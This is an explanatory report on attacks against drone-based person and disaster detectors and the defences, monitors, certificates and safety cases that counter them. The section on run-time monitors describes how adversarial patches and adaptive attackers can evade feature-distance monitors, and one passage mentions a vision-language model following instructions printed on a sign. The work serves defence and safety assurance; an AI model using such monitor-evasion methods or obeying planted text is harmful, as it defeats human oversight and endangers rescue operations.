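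ARMOR lowers confidence on motion-blurred pictures, which matters for drones. When these pictures contained no patch, its average confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

ARMOR's advantage looks much smaller when measured by average precision, which covers every possible threshold. Under the attack built against each model, ARMOR scored 0.97 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.95. The fine-tuned detector gave the patched cars low scores but still ranked nearly all of them above everything else in view. Lowering its reporting threshold might have recovered most of the cars without new training. These results come from 63 test pictures of one street, and a lower threshold would probably produce more false detections over varied ground. Lowering the threshold is still easy to test first, and it could help against a patch even though it did not help the detectors that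 failed in darkness in *AegisBench*.

### What a delay costs in the air

Masking slows the detector down, but adversarial training and ARMOR don't. A slower detector limits how fast a drone can fly, because its computer must finish each picture before the next is taken. If pictures are s metres apart and each takes t seconds to process, the drone can fly no faster than s ÷ t metres per second. At a height of 50 metres, the 20-megapixel camera from the earlier example covers an area 75 metres wide and 50 metres long in each picture. The drone takes a picture every 10 metres so that each spot appears in five, which limits its speed to 10 ÷ t metres per second.

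Suppose detection takes 1 second per picture and the drone searches for 25 minutes at its normal search speed of 10 metres a second. It then covers 75 × 10 × 1,500 square metres, or 112.5 hectares.

Zheng and colleagues timed the defences on 416 × 416-pixel pictures. A 20-megapixel picture holds about 115 such squares, and shrinking it to that size would make a person too small to find. If the defence has to process the squares one at a time, the delay is about 115 times as long.

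| Defence | Time per full picture | Highest speed | Area per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 s | 10 m/s | 112.5 ha |
| SAC | 6.1 s | 1.7 m/s | 18.6 ha |
| NutNet | 9.2 s | 1.1 m/s | 12.3 ha |
| NAPGuard | 53.8 s | 0.2 m/s | 2.1 ha |

A small drone computer would probably be slower than the one used in the experiments, though it might process several squares at once. With NutNet, the team could take a picture every 25 metres and cover 30.7 hectares, but each spot would appear in only two pictures. In most searches, losing almost three quarters of the area would do more harm than the patches the defence guards against.

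Processing the pictures after landing avoids the loss of search area. Running NutNet on the 2,600 pictures from Monviso would add about six hours on one computer. That delay would have been acceptable at Monviso, where the man had been missing for nearly a year, but not in a search for someone injured and exposed to the cold.

### Monitors for unfamiliar pictures

A run-time monitor checks whether a picture resembles those the model learned from. A common kind records the model's internal values, called features, on ordinary pictures. For each new picture it calculates a distance such as

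D = √Σ((fᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is a feature of the new picture, μᵢ is its usual average and σᵢ its usual spread. If D exceeds a limit, the monitor raises a flag.

Darkness, heavy dust and a blocked lens should be easy to flag, and an average brightness reading would be enough to detect darkness. Such checks are useful because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, the standard test sets come from calm, clear daylight, so a good score on them is no evidence that a detector works at night. A team could install these checks even if it had no concern about attackers.

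Deliberate changes are harder to flag. Wang and colleagues measured how their patches moved a detector's features. The movement aligned closely with the directions in which ordinary pictures vary, scoring above 0.9 on average, where 1 is perfect alignment. A monitor that checks for movement in unusual directions could therefore miss the patch. It might still detect the patch if the features moved unusually far, which the alignment score doesn't measure. An adaptive attacker could also search for a pattern that fools the detector while keeping D under the limit. The attack on weather forecasts got past a statistical test for excess noise in much the same way.

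False alarms limit how useful a monitor can be in a large search. The infrared detector built by Zimmer and colleagues missed 25% of attacked signs from a moving car and flagged 3% of normal ones. If a monitor had those rates on 2,600 search photographs, five of them altered, it would flag about 78 normal photographs and 4 altered ones. At the human scanning speed from the first section, a person would need about 37 minutes to check all the flagged photographs.

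A team with a spare volunteer can manage that. The software should record a flagged area as unsearched until somebody has looked at it.

### Sensors that fail separately and sensors that fail together

Comparing two sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a colour camera and a thermal camera each miss 20% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 4% of the time. Now suppose a fire blinds both cameras in 10% of cases, and each independently misses 11.1% of people in the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but both miss the same person 11.1% of the time, nearly three times as often.

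In darkness only the colour camera fails, and a printed pattern may also affect only that camera. A wildfire is worse because smoke hides people from the colour camera while flames reduce contrast in the thermal image. Until manufacturers fix the thermal weaknesses that Bhupathiraju and colleagues found, an attacker could partly reproduce this effect at night with a single heat source. Two detectors that use the same camera are even less independent, since anything that degrades the image affects both.

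Robustness also depends on how the system combines its sensors. In the thermal experiments, a model that merged the two images at the input lost far more of its score than one that analysed them separately first. Separate analysis also lets the system record what each sensor detected. It should be able to report one of three results for each sensor: a person, no person, or unable to tell. For a colour camera at midnight, the result should be "unable to tell", because treating its empty picture as evidence against a thermal detection would cause the system to miss people.

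When two working sensors disagree, the system should act on the reading that would be more dangerous to ignore. In a search, a mark from either camera should reach the operator, although this could nearly double the number of false marks. A ground robot should stop if either its camera or its LiDAR reports an obstacle. This also makes it easier to stop the robot with a false obstacle, so someone has to be able to look at the scene and send the robot on. Averaging the two readings is risky because a high-confidence false reading from one sensor can outweigh a correct one from the other.

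### People who check the output

Checking only the pictures that the software flags, as Cal Fire's staff do, can remove false alarms but can't recover a fire or a person that the software missed, because nobody opens the picture. If the detector finds a share r of the people and reviewers confirm a share c of its correct marks, the combined recall is

r × c.

On clear wilderness pictures, the *AegisBench* detectors found about 77% of people. Perfect reviewers would not change that figure, but reviewers who wrongly dismissed one in twenty correct detections would lower it to 73%.

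To find people the software missed, somebody has to look at the pictures it left unmarked. A person can often see what an attack has hidden from the software, but at 18 seconds per 2,500 square metres, checking one Monviso picture takes 27 seconds and checking all 2,600 takes about 19.5 hours.

Suppose the software has missed a hiker in all five pictures that show him, and a reviewer who opens one of those pictures has an 80% chance of noticing him. Opening a random tenth of all the pictures takes two hours and gives the reviewer about a 34% chance of finding him. Opening every fifth picture along the route takes nearly four hours, but it covers all the ground once and raises the chance to 80%. A team should therefore choose pictures by where they were taken, starting with the places where the missing person is most likely to be.

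Random sampling is better for measuring how often the software fails. After a flood, reviewers might open 200 of 2,400 unmarked pictures and find six that show a person. That would suggest about 72 such pictures in all, though with only six found, the true number could easily be half or double that. In a mountain search for one missing person, the sample will usually contain nobody and reveal little about the detector.

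### Government tests of complete systems

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two programmes on attacks of this kind. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack. DARPA says GARD also produced tools anyone can use, including Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences. Other parts of the Defense Department were due to receive GARD's results in fiscal 2024.

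GARD's tests were more realistic than those using standard image datasets, but they were still partly digital. In its seventh evaluation, testers pasted patches into images from a driving simulator, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). They didn't place the patches in the simulated scene, where the simulator's lighting and camera would have affected them. Defences that passed had not been tested against patches weakened by printing and distance, or against an attacker who designs patches to withstand those effects.

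The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete vehicles outdoors. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, this is because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk to fielded military systems remains largely unknown. A team of attackers will combine physical objects, hacking, radio interference and attacks on the model.

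Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two nine-month exercises, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. The attackers try to reduce the vehicle's average speed and to make the drone's missions fail. Their effectiveness R is

R = 1 ÷ (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h manages 8 km/h under attack, P is 0.4. With T at 0.5, C at 0.6 and equal weights, R is 2. The plan requires R to rise 20% above its starting value by the third of four experiments. For the drone, however, the slides use the mission failure rate in the top half of P, which would lower R when an attack succeeds,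 so that part of the formula probably needs correcting.

Including time and cost improves on most academic tests, which count only successes. But R measures how good the attackers have become, so R alone won't show whether any defence works.

The drone has an ordinary camera and possibly a thermal one, much like a search drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the attackers must consider effects on several sensors. The exercise could therefore provide evidence of how sensors compare, which tests of a single camera can't.

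A search in October 2026 found no published results from SABER. The companies joined only recently. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported one contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced another in May for physical attack techniques and field tests. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, describes four months of preparation before the ground exercise. If preparation began in February, the drone exercise would end in late 2027. Bastian's plan separates classified work from the rest, so rescue services may see only part of the results.

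## What mathematical guarantees cover

A field exercise like SABER can show that a defence withstood the attacks testers tried, but a better attacker might still defeat it. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output on a given input. Its value to a rescue team depends on whether that set includes changes an attacker could really make.

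### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can turn any classifier into one with a provable tolerance to small perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how much tolerance it provides in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The software makes many copies of a picture and adds fresh random noise to each, with a typical size of σ per colour value. It classifies every copy and takes the most common answer, such as "person". From the count, it calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

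R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here length means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. This two-class version also works for more classes if the software treats all the other answers as a single class.

To see why it works, think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the picture. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud by the length of δ. In the worst case, the boundary between "person" and the other answers is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, so the shift carries as many copies across it as possible. The probability of "person" then falls to

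Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ÷ σ),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Their experiments used 100 copies to guess the winning answer and another 100,000 to estimate p, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Classifying one without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of pictures. An attacker can cause such close votes, so a search tool should send those pictures to a person.

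### How little a radius of 0.41 allows

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.645 and R is about 0.41, for colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 4/255 on every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture has a length of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is about fifteen times R. The poster seen from 100 metres covers 44 × 31 pixels, and changing all 4,092 of its values across the full range gives a length of about 64.

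Within a radius of 0.41, an attacker could change about 11,000 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step each, or a single value by 105 steps. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' best reported results on ImageNet. The last column gives the change per value if the attacker spreads the total change evenly over a 224 × 224 picture.

| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Even change per value |
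|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 steps |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 steps |

The adversarially trained ImageNet models in the previous section averaged 46.7% accuracy under an attack of four steps per value. Smoothing guaranteed a similar accuracy, but only for changes about a twelfth as large. A smoothed model may withstand much larger changes than anyone can prove, because a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

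These results are from 2019, and later models probably do better, but the number of copies limits the radius for any model. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ at the same confidence. Certifying a length of 6.1 would therefore require σ to be about 1.6 times the entire brightness range.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, because an object spread over more pixels stays recognisable. This helps if a higher-resolution camera puts more pixels on the person, but not if the extra pixels only show more hillside.

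Researchers have extended randomized smoothing beyond models that assign one label to a whole image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) covers models that label every pixel, as some damage-mapping models do, and *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies the idea to medical images. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) cites earlier work that certifies an object detector using medians instead of a majority vote, as well as methods that certify against image deformations.

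A non-exhaustive search found no certificates computed on aerial, satellite or disaster images. Producing some would be fairly easy. The AIDERV2 disaster classifier is a ResNet-50, the same design that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet. After retraining it on noisy images, researchers could certify its 400 test images in about 12 hours at the speed reported in 2019.

### Covering every possible patch

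A patch changes its pixels too much for smoothing to guarantee a correct answer, but it occupies only part of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore masks parts of the picture in turn and compares the model's answers. Its guarantee allows for an attacker who knows everything about the defence, puts the patch anywhere and fills it with any pattern, but the defender has to assume a maximum patch size.

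If the patch is at most p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 224 × 224 picture and a patch covering 2% of it, p is 32. With six mask positions in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 from the left edge. A patch that sticks out beyond pixel 63 must begin at pixel 33 or later, which is where the second mask begins. The same holds for every neighbouring pair and in the vertical direction, so at least one of the 36 masks covers the whole patch.

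When a patch makes the model label a flood "normal", the software cannot identify in advance which mask covers the patch. It therefore classifies the picture once under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the picture again. If all the second-round answers for a mask match its minority answer, the software returns that answer. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

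To certify a test picture, researchers take the clean version and check every pair of masks, 666 different combinations in this example. If the model answers "flood" for all of them, no patch up to the assumed size can make the defence return anything else. There are only three ways in which it could go wrong:

- All the first-round answers are "normal". This is impossible because one mask covers the patch and yields "flood".
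- The software accepts "normal" as a minority answer. This is impossible because one of the second masks covers the patch and yields "flood", which breaks the agreement.
- The software returns "normal" as the majority answer. This is impossible because the mask covering the patch gave the minority answer "flood", and every second mask then confirmed it.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certified that 62.1% of pictures would still be classified correctly under attack from a square patch covering 2% of the picture. No adaptive attack within those limits can push accuracy on the test set below 62.1%, so the researchers did not need to invent stronger attacks to test the defence, as they would have without a proof.

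The guarantee weakens when the attacker can use a larger patch or split the same area between two patches. Certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 × 112. In a smaller test of 500 pictures, it was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

Each picture took 672 milliseconds on average. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. A 20-megapixel search photograph holds about 400 squares of 224 × 224 pixels. At these speeds, checking all 2,600 Monviso photographs would take about eight days, or about 23 hours with fewer masks.

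### Small people and changing heights

Objects in ImageNet pictures often fill much of the frame, but in a search photograph, a standing person seen from 100 metres easily fits inside a 32 × 32 square, the size of the assumed patch. Double masking can't normally certify a person that small. Its masks have to cover every possible square of that size, so one of them also covers the person. The masked image then shows an empty hillside, and the certification check fails.

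A better masking method would not solve this problem, because an attacker who can repaint any 32 × 32 square could paint grass over the person, and no software can detect a person whose pixels have all been replaced. A useful certificate for searches would have to assume that the patch lies beside the person or covers only part of them.

The assumed patch also has to be large enough to contain the poster as it appears from the flight's altitude. From 100 metres, the poster covers about 2.7% of a 224 × 224 picture, but a certificate for a square covering 3% would not apply, because the poster is 44 pixels wide and the square is only 39. From 50 metres, the poster is 87 pixels wide. A team that flies lower to see people better would therefore need a certificate for a larger patch, which fewer pictures would pass.

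### Faster masking, alarms and object detection

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the two rounds with one in which six masks cover each possible patch position. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the software returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority answer. They report 75.5% certified accuracy for the same 2% patch on ImageNet, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

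The paper's four theorems concern how the masks cover the patch, but this voting rule can fail even when the coverage is perfect. Suppose six masks cover the whole patch and yield "flood", and a seventh covers enough of it to yield "flood" too. If all the other masks yield "normal", neither label appears exactly six times, so the software returns "normal". The 75.5% figure should not count as a proven minimum until a proof also covers the voting rule.

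The claimed saving in time also depends on the number of masks. The setting for a 2% patch needs 1,176 masks by the paper's formula. PatchCleanser needs only 36 classifications when the first-round answers agree, and 1,296 in the worst case. *PatchCURE* (2023) can save time in another way, by applying the masks to features partway through the network so that only the later layers run again for each mask.

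Some certificates guarantee an alarm instead of a correct answer. This is called certified detection, and it refers to detecting attacks rather than objects. Xiang and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this kind, Minority Reports, with the same masks. It reached 74.3%, because noticing an attack is easier than recovering the right label. An attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which could stop a driverless vehicle. A search team could have someone check the flagged images, provided there are not too many.

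Certified alarms used to exclude pictures that the model misclassified even without a patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended them to some of those pictures. That could matter in rescue, where detectors already miss many people. PatchCleanser's certificates need a clean picture with a known label, which a search team doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify pictures that already carry a patch when the system receives them.

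Certificates for object detection are less developed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists ObjectSeeker, a 2023 method that certifies detectors against patches meant to hide objects. Two searches found no successor from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to classifiers that can give a picture several labels. Such a classifier might guarantee the label "person" for a picture with a person in it, but it would not mark where the person is.

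### Verifying the network's arithmetic

Smoothing and masking use only a model's answers, while network verification follows the calculations inside the model. Its simplest form finds the range of values each unit can produce. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the allowed changes keep a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for every unit until it has a range for each final score. If the lowest possible score for "person" is above the highest possible score for any other answer, no allowed change can alter the result.

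The ranges can be much too wide because the calculation doesn't account for how the units' values are related. If a and b are copies of the same value between 0 and 1, then a − b is always 0, but the range calculation gives −1 to 1. A bounding method may therefore fail to certify a picture that is safe.

Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. In many networks, each unit outputs zero if its total is negative and passes on a positive total unchanged. If the verifier can't determine a total's sign, it examines both cases separately, so thirty such units can create more than a billion combinations. Branch-and-bound programs reduce the work by calculating ranges for whole groups of cases and dropping each group once its ranges prove it safe.

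Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe much larger tasks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives the sizes that entrants attempted, but a program may not have completed a proof at every size.

| Network | Parameters | Input | What the program tries to prove |
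|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 flight values | The advice stays within set rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 32 × 32 picture | The label survives changes of 1/255 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | 32 × 56 picture | The label survives tiny camera movements |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 224 × 224 picture | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all |

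The camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers that distance in a millionth of a second.

Another task, the closest to what a search needs, requires the program to prove that a detector will still report an object in at least one box, with enough confidence, under any allowed perturbation. The detector is a much reduced version of YOLOv2 that takes pictures of 52 × 52 pixels. From 100 metres, such a picture would cover ground about 1.4 metres wide, and one search photograph would contain about 7,400 areas of that size.

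Errors in the software that issues a certificate can also make it false. The competition includes problems with known answers to expose such errors, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one. Rounding can also lead to false certificates in smoothing. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes a specially built classifier that received certificates with a radius of 3 for 1,000 pictures, even though each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The paper offers a correction that adds almost no computing time.

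### Failures outside the certified set

Smoothing guarantees that an answer won't change within the certified radius, even if the answer is wrong. A smoothed classifier that failed in the dark, as the *AegisBench* detectors did, would answer "no person" for nearly every noisy copy, so p would be close to 1 and the radius close to its maximum. A nearly black picture could therefore receive one of the largest certified radii in the search. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set by counting only correct answers, but it can't be calculated during a new search because the correct answers aren't known.

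Certificates also apply only to the recorded picture. In the earlier thermal example, a hot object lowered a person's shade from 255 to 26. Over a person of 100 pixels, that change alone has a length of about 9, or 22 times the certified radius of 0.41. The hot object also darkens the ground, so no mask of limited size can remove its effect. A false GPS position does not change the picture, so the picture's certificate stays valid even though the position is wrong.

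None of these certificates covers a model that correctly reads misleading text on a sign and then follows an instruction it should have ignored. A printed sign is geometrically a patch, so a large enough mask could hide it. But PatchCleanser compares answers from a fixed list of labels, and a vision-language model can express the same answer in many ways and may also choose an action.

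## Building and judging a safety case

A certificate covers one image and one kind of change to it. An agency deciding whether to fly a search drone also has to weigh flight tests, sensor experiments and the rescuers' procedures. A safety case combines all of these in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety case for software that finds fires in satellite images. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme in York calls it the first for a machine-learned wildfire alert system. According to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, the team tested the detector in a mission simulator that included the target hardware.

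Suppose a mountain rescue service has a search drone with colour and thermal cameras. Software marks anything in the images that might be a person, a volunteer checks the marks, and a coordinator decides where to send a team. The drone can also choose its own landing spot if its battery runs low.

### The claim and the assumed attackers

Nobody can test a claim that the drone is "safe", so the service has to state what the system will do and under which conditions. It might claim that the detector marks at least 70% of the adults visible in pictures taken in daylight and clear air, from 40 to 60 metres above open ground or thin woodland. It would add that nobody will treat ground as searched just because the software marked nothing there.

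The 70% is a little below the roughly 77% recall the *AegisBench* detectors reached on clear wilderness pictures. The claim doesn't cover darkness, smoke or dust, where the same detectors did far worse. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend reporting a separate result for each condition. Their test software runs on one consumer graphics card, so the service could test its own detector under the same conditions.

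The service then has to list the attackers it is planning for. NIST, the US standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST AI 100-2) in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. The taxonomy supplies a common vocabulary, not a test that a system can pass. Using it, the service might plan for:

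- someone hiding from a police search, who controls their own clothing and can practise on a public detector;
- someone who plants altered examples in a dataset or model that the service downloads;
- careless people with drones, jammers or fires, who have no wish to mislead anybody but have caused much of the recorded interference.

This list excludes attackers who can alter files on the service's own computers, because ordinary computer security has to stop them. The safety case must state this exclusion, since the claim would not hold against such attackers.

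### What AMLAS requires at each stage

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

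| Stage | What the developers have to produce | For the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the machine-learning component | Mark visible people; the volunteer and coordinator do the rest |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, validated by experts or in simulation | 70% recall in the stated conditions, whether people stand, sit or lie |
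| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Pictures from the service's own camera, heights and terrain, in every season |
| 4. Model learning | A log of the choice of model and settings, with internal test results | Reasons for choosing this detector and its reporting threshold |
| 5. Verification | A check of every safety requirement, independent of the developers and on data they have not seen | Volunteers and dummies in places that other people chose |
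| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system, a log of predicted errors, and monitoring | Training flights alongside the present search method |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian detector used in emergency braking, with 34 pieces of evidence from the whole process. In *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi report that developers have applied AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning components, in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace.

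The three datasets are harder to keep separate when the pictures come from video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A random split would put almost the same picture in both the training and verification sets, and the detector would score well by memorising it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani avoided this by keeping each group of related frames in a single set. A rescue service could do the same by keeping all the frames from each flight in one set.

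AMLAS includes security in the safety requirements only when it affects safety, such as when a patterned jacket can hide a casualty or a fugitive. At the deployment stage, developers list the erroneous inputs they expect, including those from adversarial behaviour, and design a response to each. For example, a light meter could detect when the drone has left the conditions covered by the safety claim, and the software would then record the ground as unsearched.

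In the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from several frames, which compensates for errors in single frames. This rule doesn't suit a mountain search, because it would discard a hiker whom the detector found in only two pictures out of five. The service should send the volunteer every mark, even one that appears in a single picture, and accept more false alarms.

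### Evidence for three hazards

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so the component's developers need a wider safety assessment to learn how it could contribute to harm. For the search drone, the main hazards are a missed person, a diverted team and an unsafe landing.

| Hazard | Evidence the service could gather | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a visible person | Hidden volunteers and dummies, tests in each condition, red-team clothing | Patterns nobody tried, and casualties who look unlike the dummies |
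| A false or misplaced mark diverts a team | Flights over empty ground, marks compared with surveyed points, practice without satellite navigation | Spoofing that shifts positions by a believable distance |
| The drone lands on a person or obstacle | Repeated landings, including near mirrors, stripes and printed signs | Rare surfaces, and failures too infrequent for trials to reveal |

Reducing one hazard can increase another. A detector with a very low reporting threshold would miss few people but would often send teams to rocks and tree stumps. The claim therefore needs both a minimum recall and a limit on false marks, and the service has to choose them before it sees the test results.

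Restricting the drone to landing sites the pilot chose before take-off is an easier way to address the landing hazard than improving the software. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a backup without machine learning can reduce how much has to be shown about the learned component. With this restriction, the service no longer has to show that the software can recognise a safe roof or clearing, but it still has to show that the drone can reach the chosen site when satellite navigation fails.

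### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the service keeps automatic landing and tests it 300 times without a failure. If f is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If all 300 trials succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

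At a rate of 1%, a service that flies 500 times a year could have five unsafe landings a year, which would still be consistent with its test results. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 landings without a failure. One failure in the 300 test landings would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The recall claim allows some misses, so it needs a different calculation. If the detector marks 231 of 300 hidden volunteers and dummies, its measured recall is 77% and the 95% lower bound on its true recall is about 73%, which supports the claim of at least 70%.

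Both results assume that the trials are independent. If the service made ten landings on each of 30 days, and each day's light and ground conditions determined all ten outcomes, it ran only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%. Similarly, 300 frames from one flight can provide little more evidence than a single trial.

The trials must also resemble real searches. Suppose the detector finds 77% of people by day and nobody at night, and one search in five happens at night. Its recall over a year would be about 62%, even though every daytime test supported the claim.

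Attackers are harder to test for because they choose the conditions. Suppose one clothing pattern in a thousand hides its wearer completely. A tester who picked patterns at random for 300 flights would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and the true failure rate of 0.1% would be well within the 1% bound. But someone who found and wore one of those patterns would go undetected every time. More random trials would measure the average failure rate more precisely, but not the failure rate against someone who chooses a pattern deliberately.

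### What red-team trials add

A red team is a group of testers who try to make the system fail. A single success disproves the claim that clothing cannot hide a person from the detector. The testers can also find out how much knowledge, time and equipment the attack took, and whether a volunteer viewing a picture the software left unmarked noticed the odd jacket.

Adversarial test results do not give a failure rate. Suppose two testers spend ten days improving a pattern on a jacket, and the detector misses the wearer on 12 of 40 flights. That 30% depends on how quickly the testers learned, because they used each flight to improve the next design. Better testers would get a higher rate, and so would the same pair if they counted only the last ten flights. Nobody knows what share of the people on a mountain would wear such a jacket, either.

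Once the testers have finished and settled on one pattern, the service can get a fair estimate of its miss rate by flying over it 60 more times at random angles and times of day. The estimate applies only to that pattern in those conditions. The service can use it in the safety case to compare defences, but not to calculate an overall risk, because the number of attackers is unknown.

A red team that finds nothing provides weaker evidence than 300 successful landings, because its attempts are not a representative sample of possible attacks. The safety case should record what the team knew about the detector, what it tried and for how long. For example, it could state that two testers with the model's code found no working pattern in ten days. That result would not justify the much broader claim that the detector resists adversarial clothing.

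### Remaining doubt and the fallback search

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. One defeater for the recall claim is that volunteers in a test tend to wear bright jackets and stay in the open, while an injured person may lie half under a bush. The service can partly address this by testing with dummies in dull clothing, some of them partly covered. It can't rule out that a future attacker will find a better pattern, so the safety case should record that doubt, along with a procedure to limit the harm.

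For a missed person, that procedure is the human check of every fifth picture, which took one reviewer 3.9 hours in the earlier Monviso estimate and had an 80% chance of success. The software finishes within an hour at one second per picture, and a reviewer who checks its marks finds 73% of people. If the software and the reviewer miss people independently, the chances of having found the hiker are as follows.

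| Search method | After one hour | After four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 21% | 80% |
| Software with checked marks | 73% | 73% |
| Both at once | 79% | 95% |
| Both at once, with the hiker hidden from the software | 21% | 80% |

The table supports using the detector even though it misses more than a quarter of people, because it finds most of the others much sooner. The table also supports starting the human search immediately. An attack that hides the hiker from the software mainly delays the find if people are also searching, but otherwise reduces the chance of a find to zero.

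That time matters because Vinaykumar and Kamasani cite incident data showing that the odds of a good outcome fall as a search goes on. The 80% is also probably too high for someone who has been reviewing footage for several hours. Pyrrö, Naseri and Jung (2021), in *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection*, describe manual inspection of drone footage as slow, tedious and prone to error. A service that relies on this fallback should test it with hidden targets too, and rotate its reviewers.

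Other warnings need different responses. If the thermal picture goes dark around a hot spot, the pilot turns the camera away from that spot. If the drone's reported position jumps, the coordinator compares the picture with the terrain before sending anyone. When neither camera works, the drone lands at its chosen site and ground teams search as they did before the service bought the drone.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

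The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. The article sets no minimum score, so a developer has to argue what level is appropriate, and a safety case is one way to do that.

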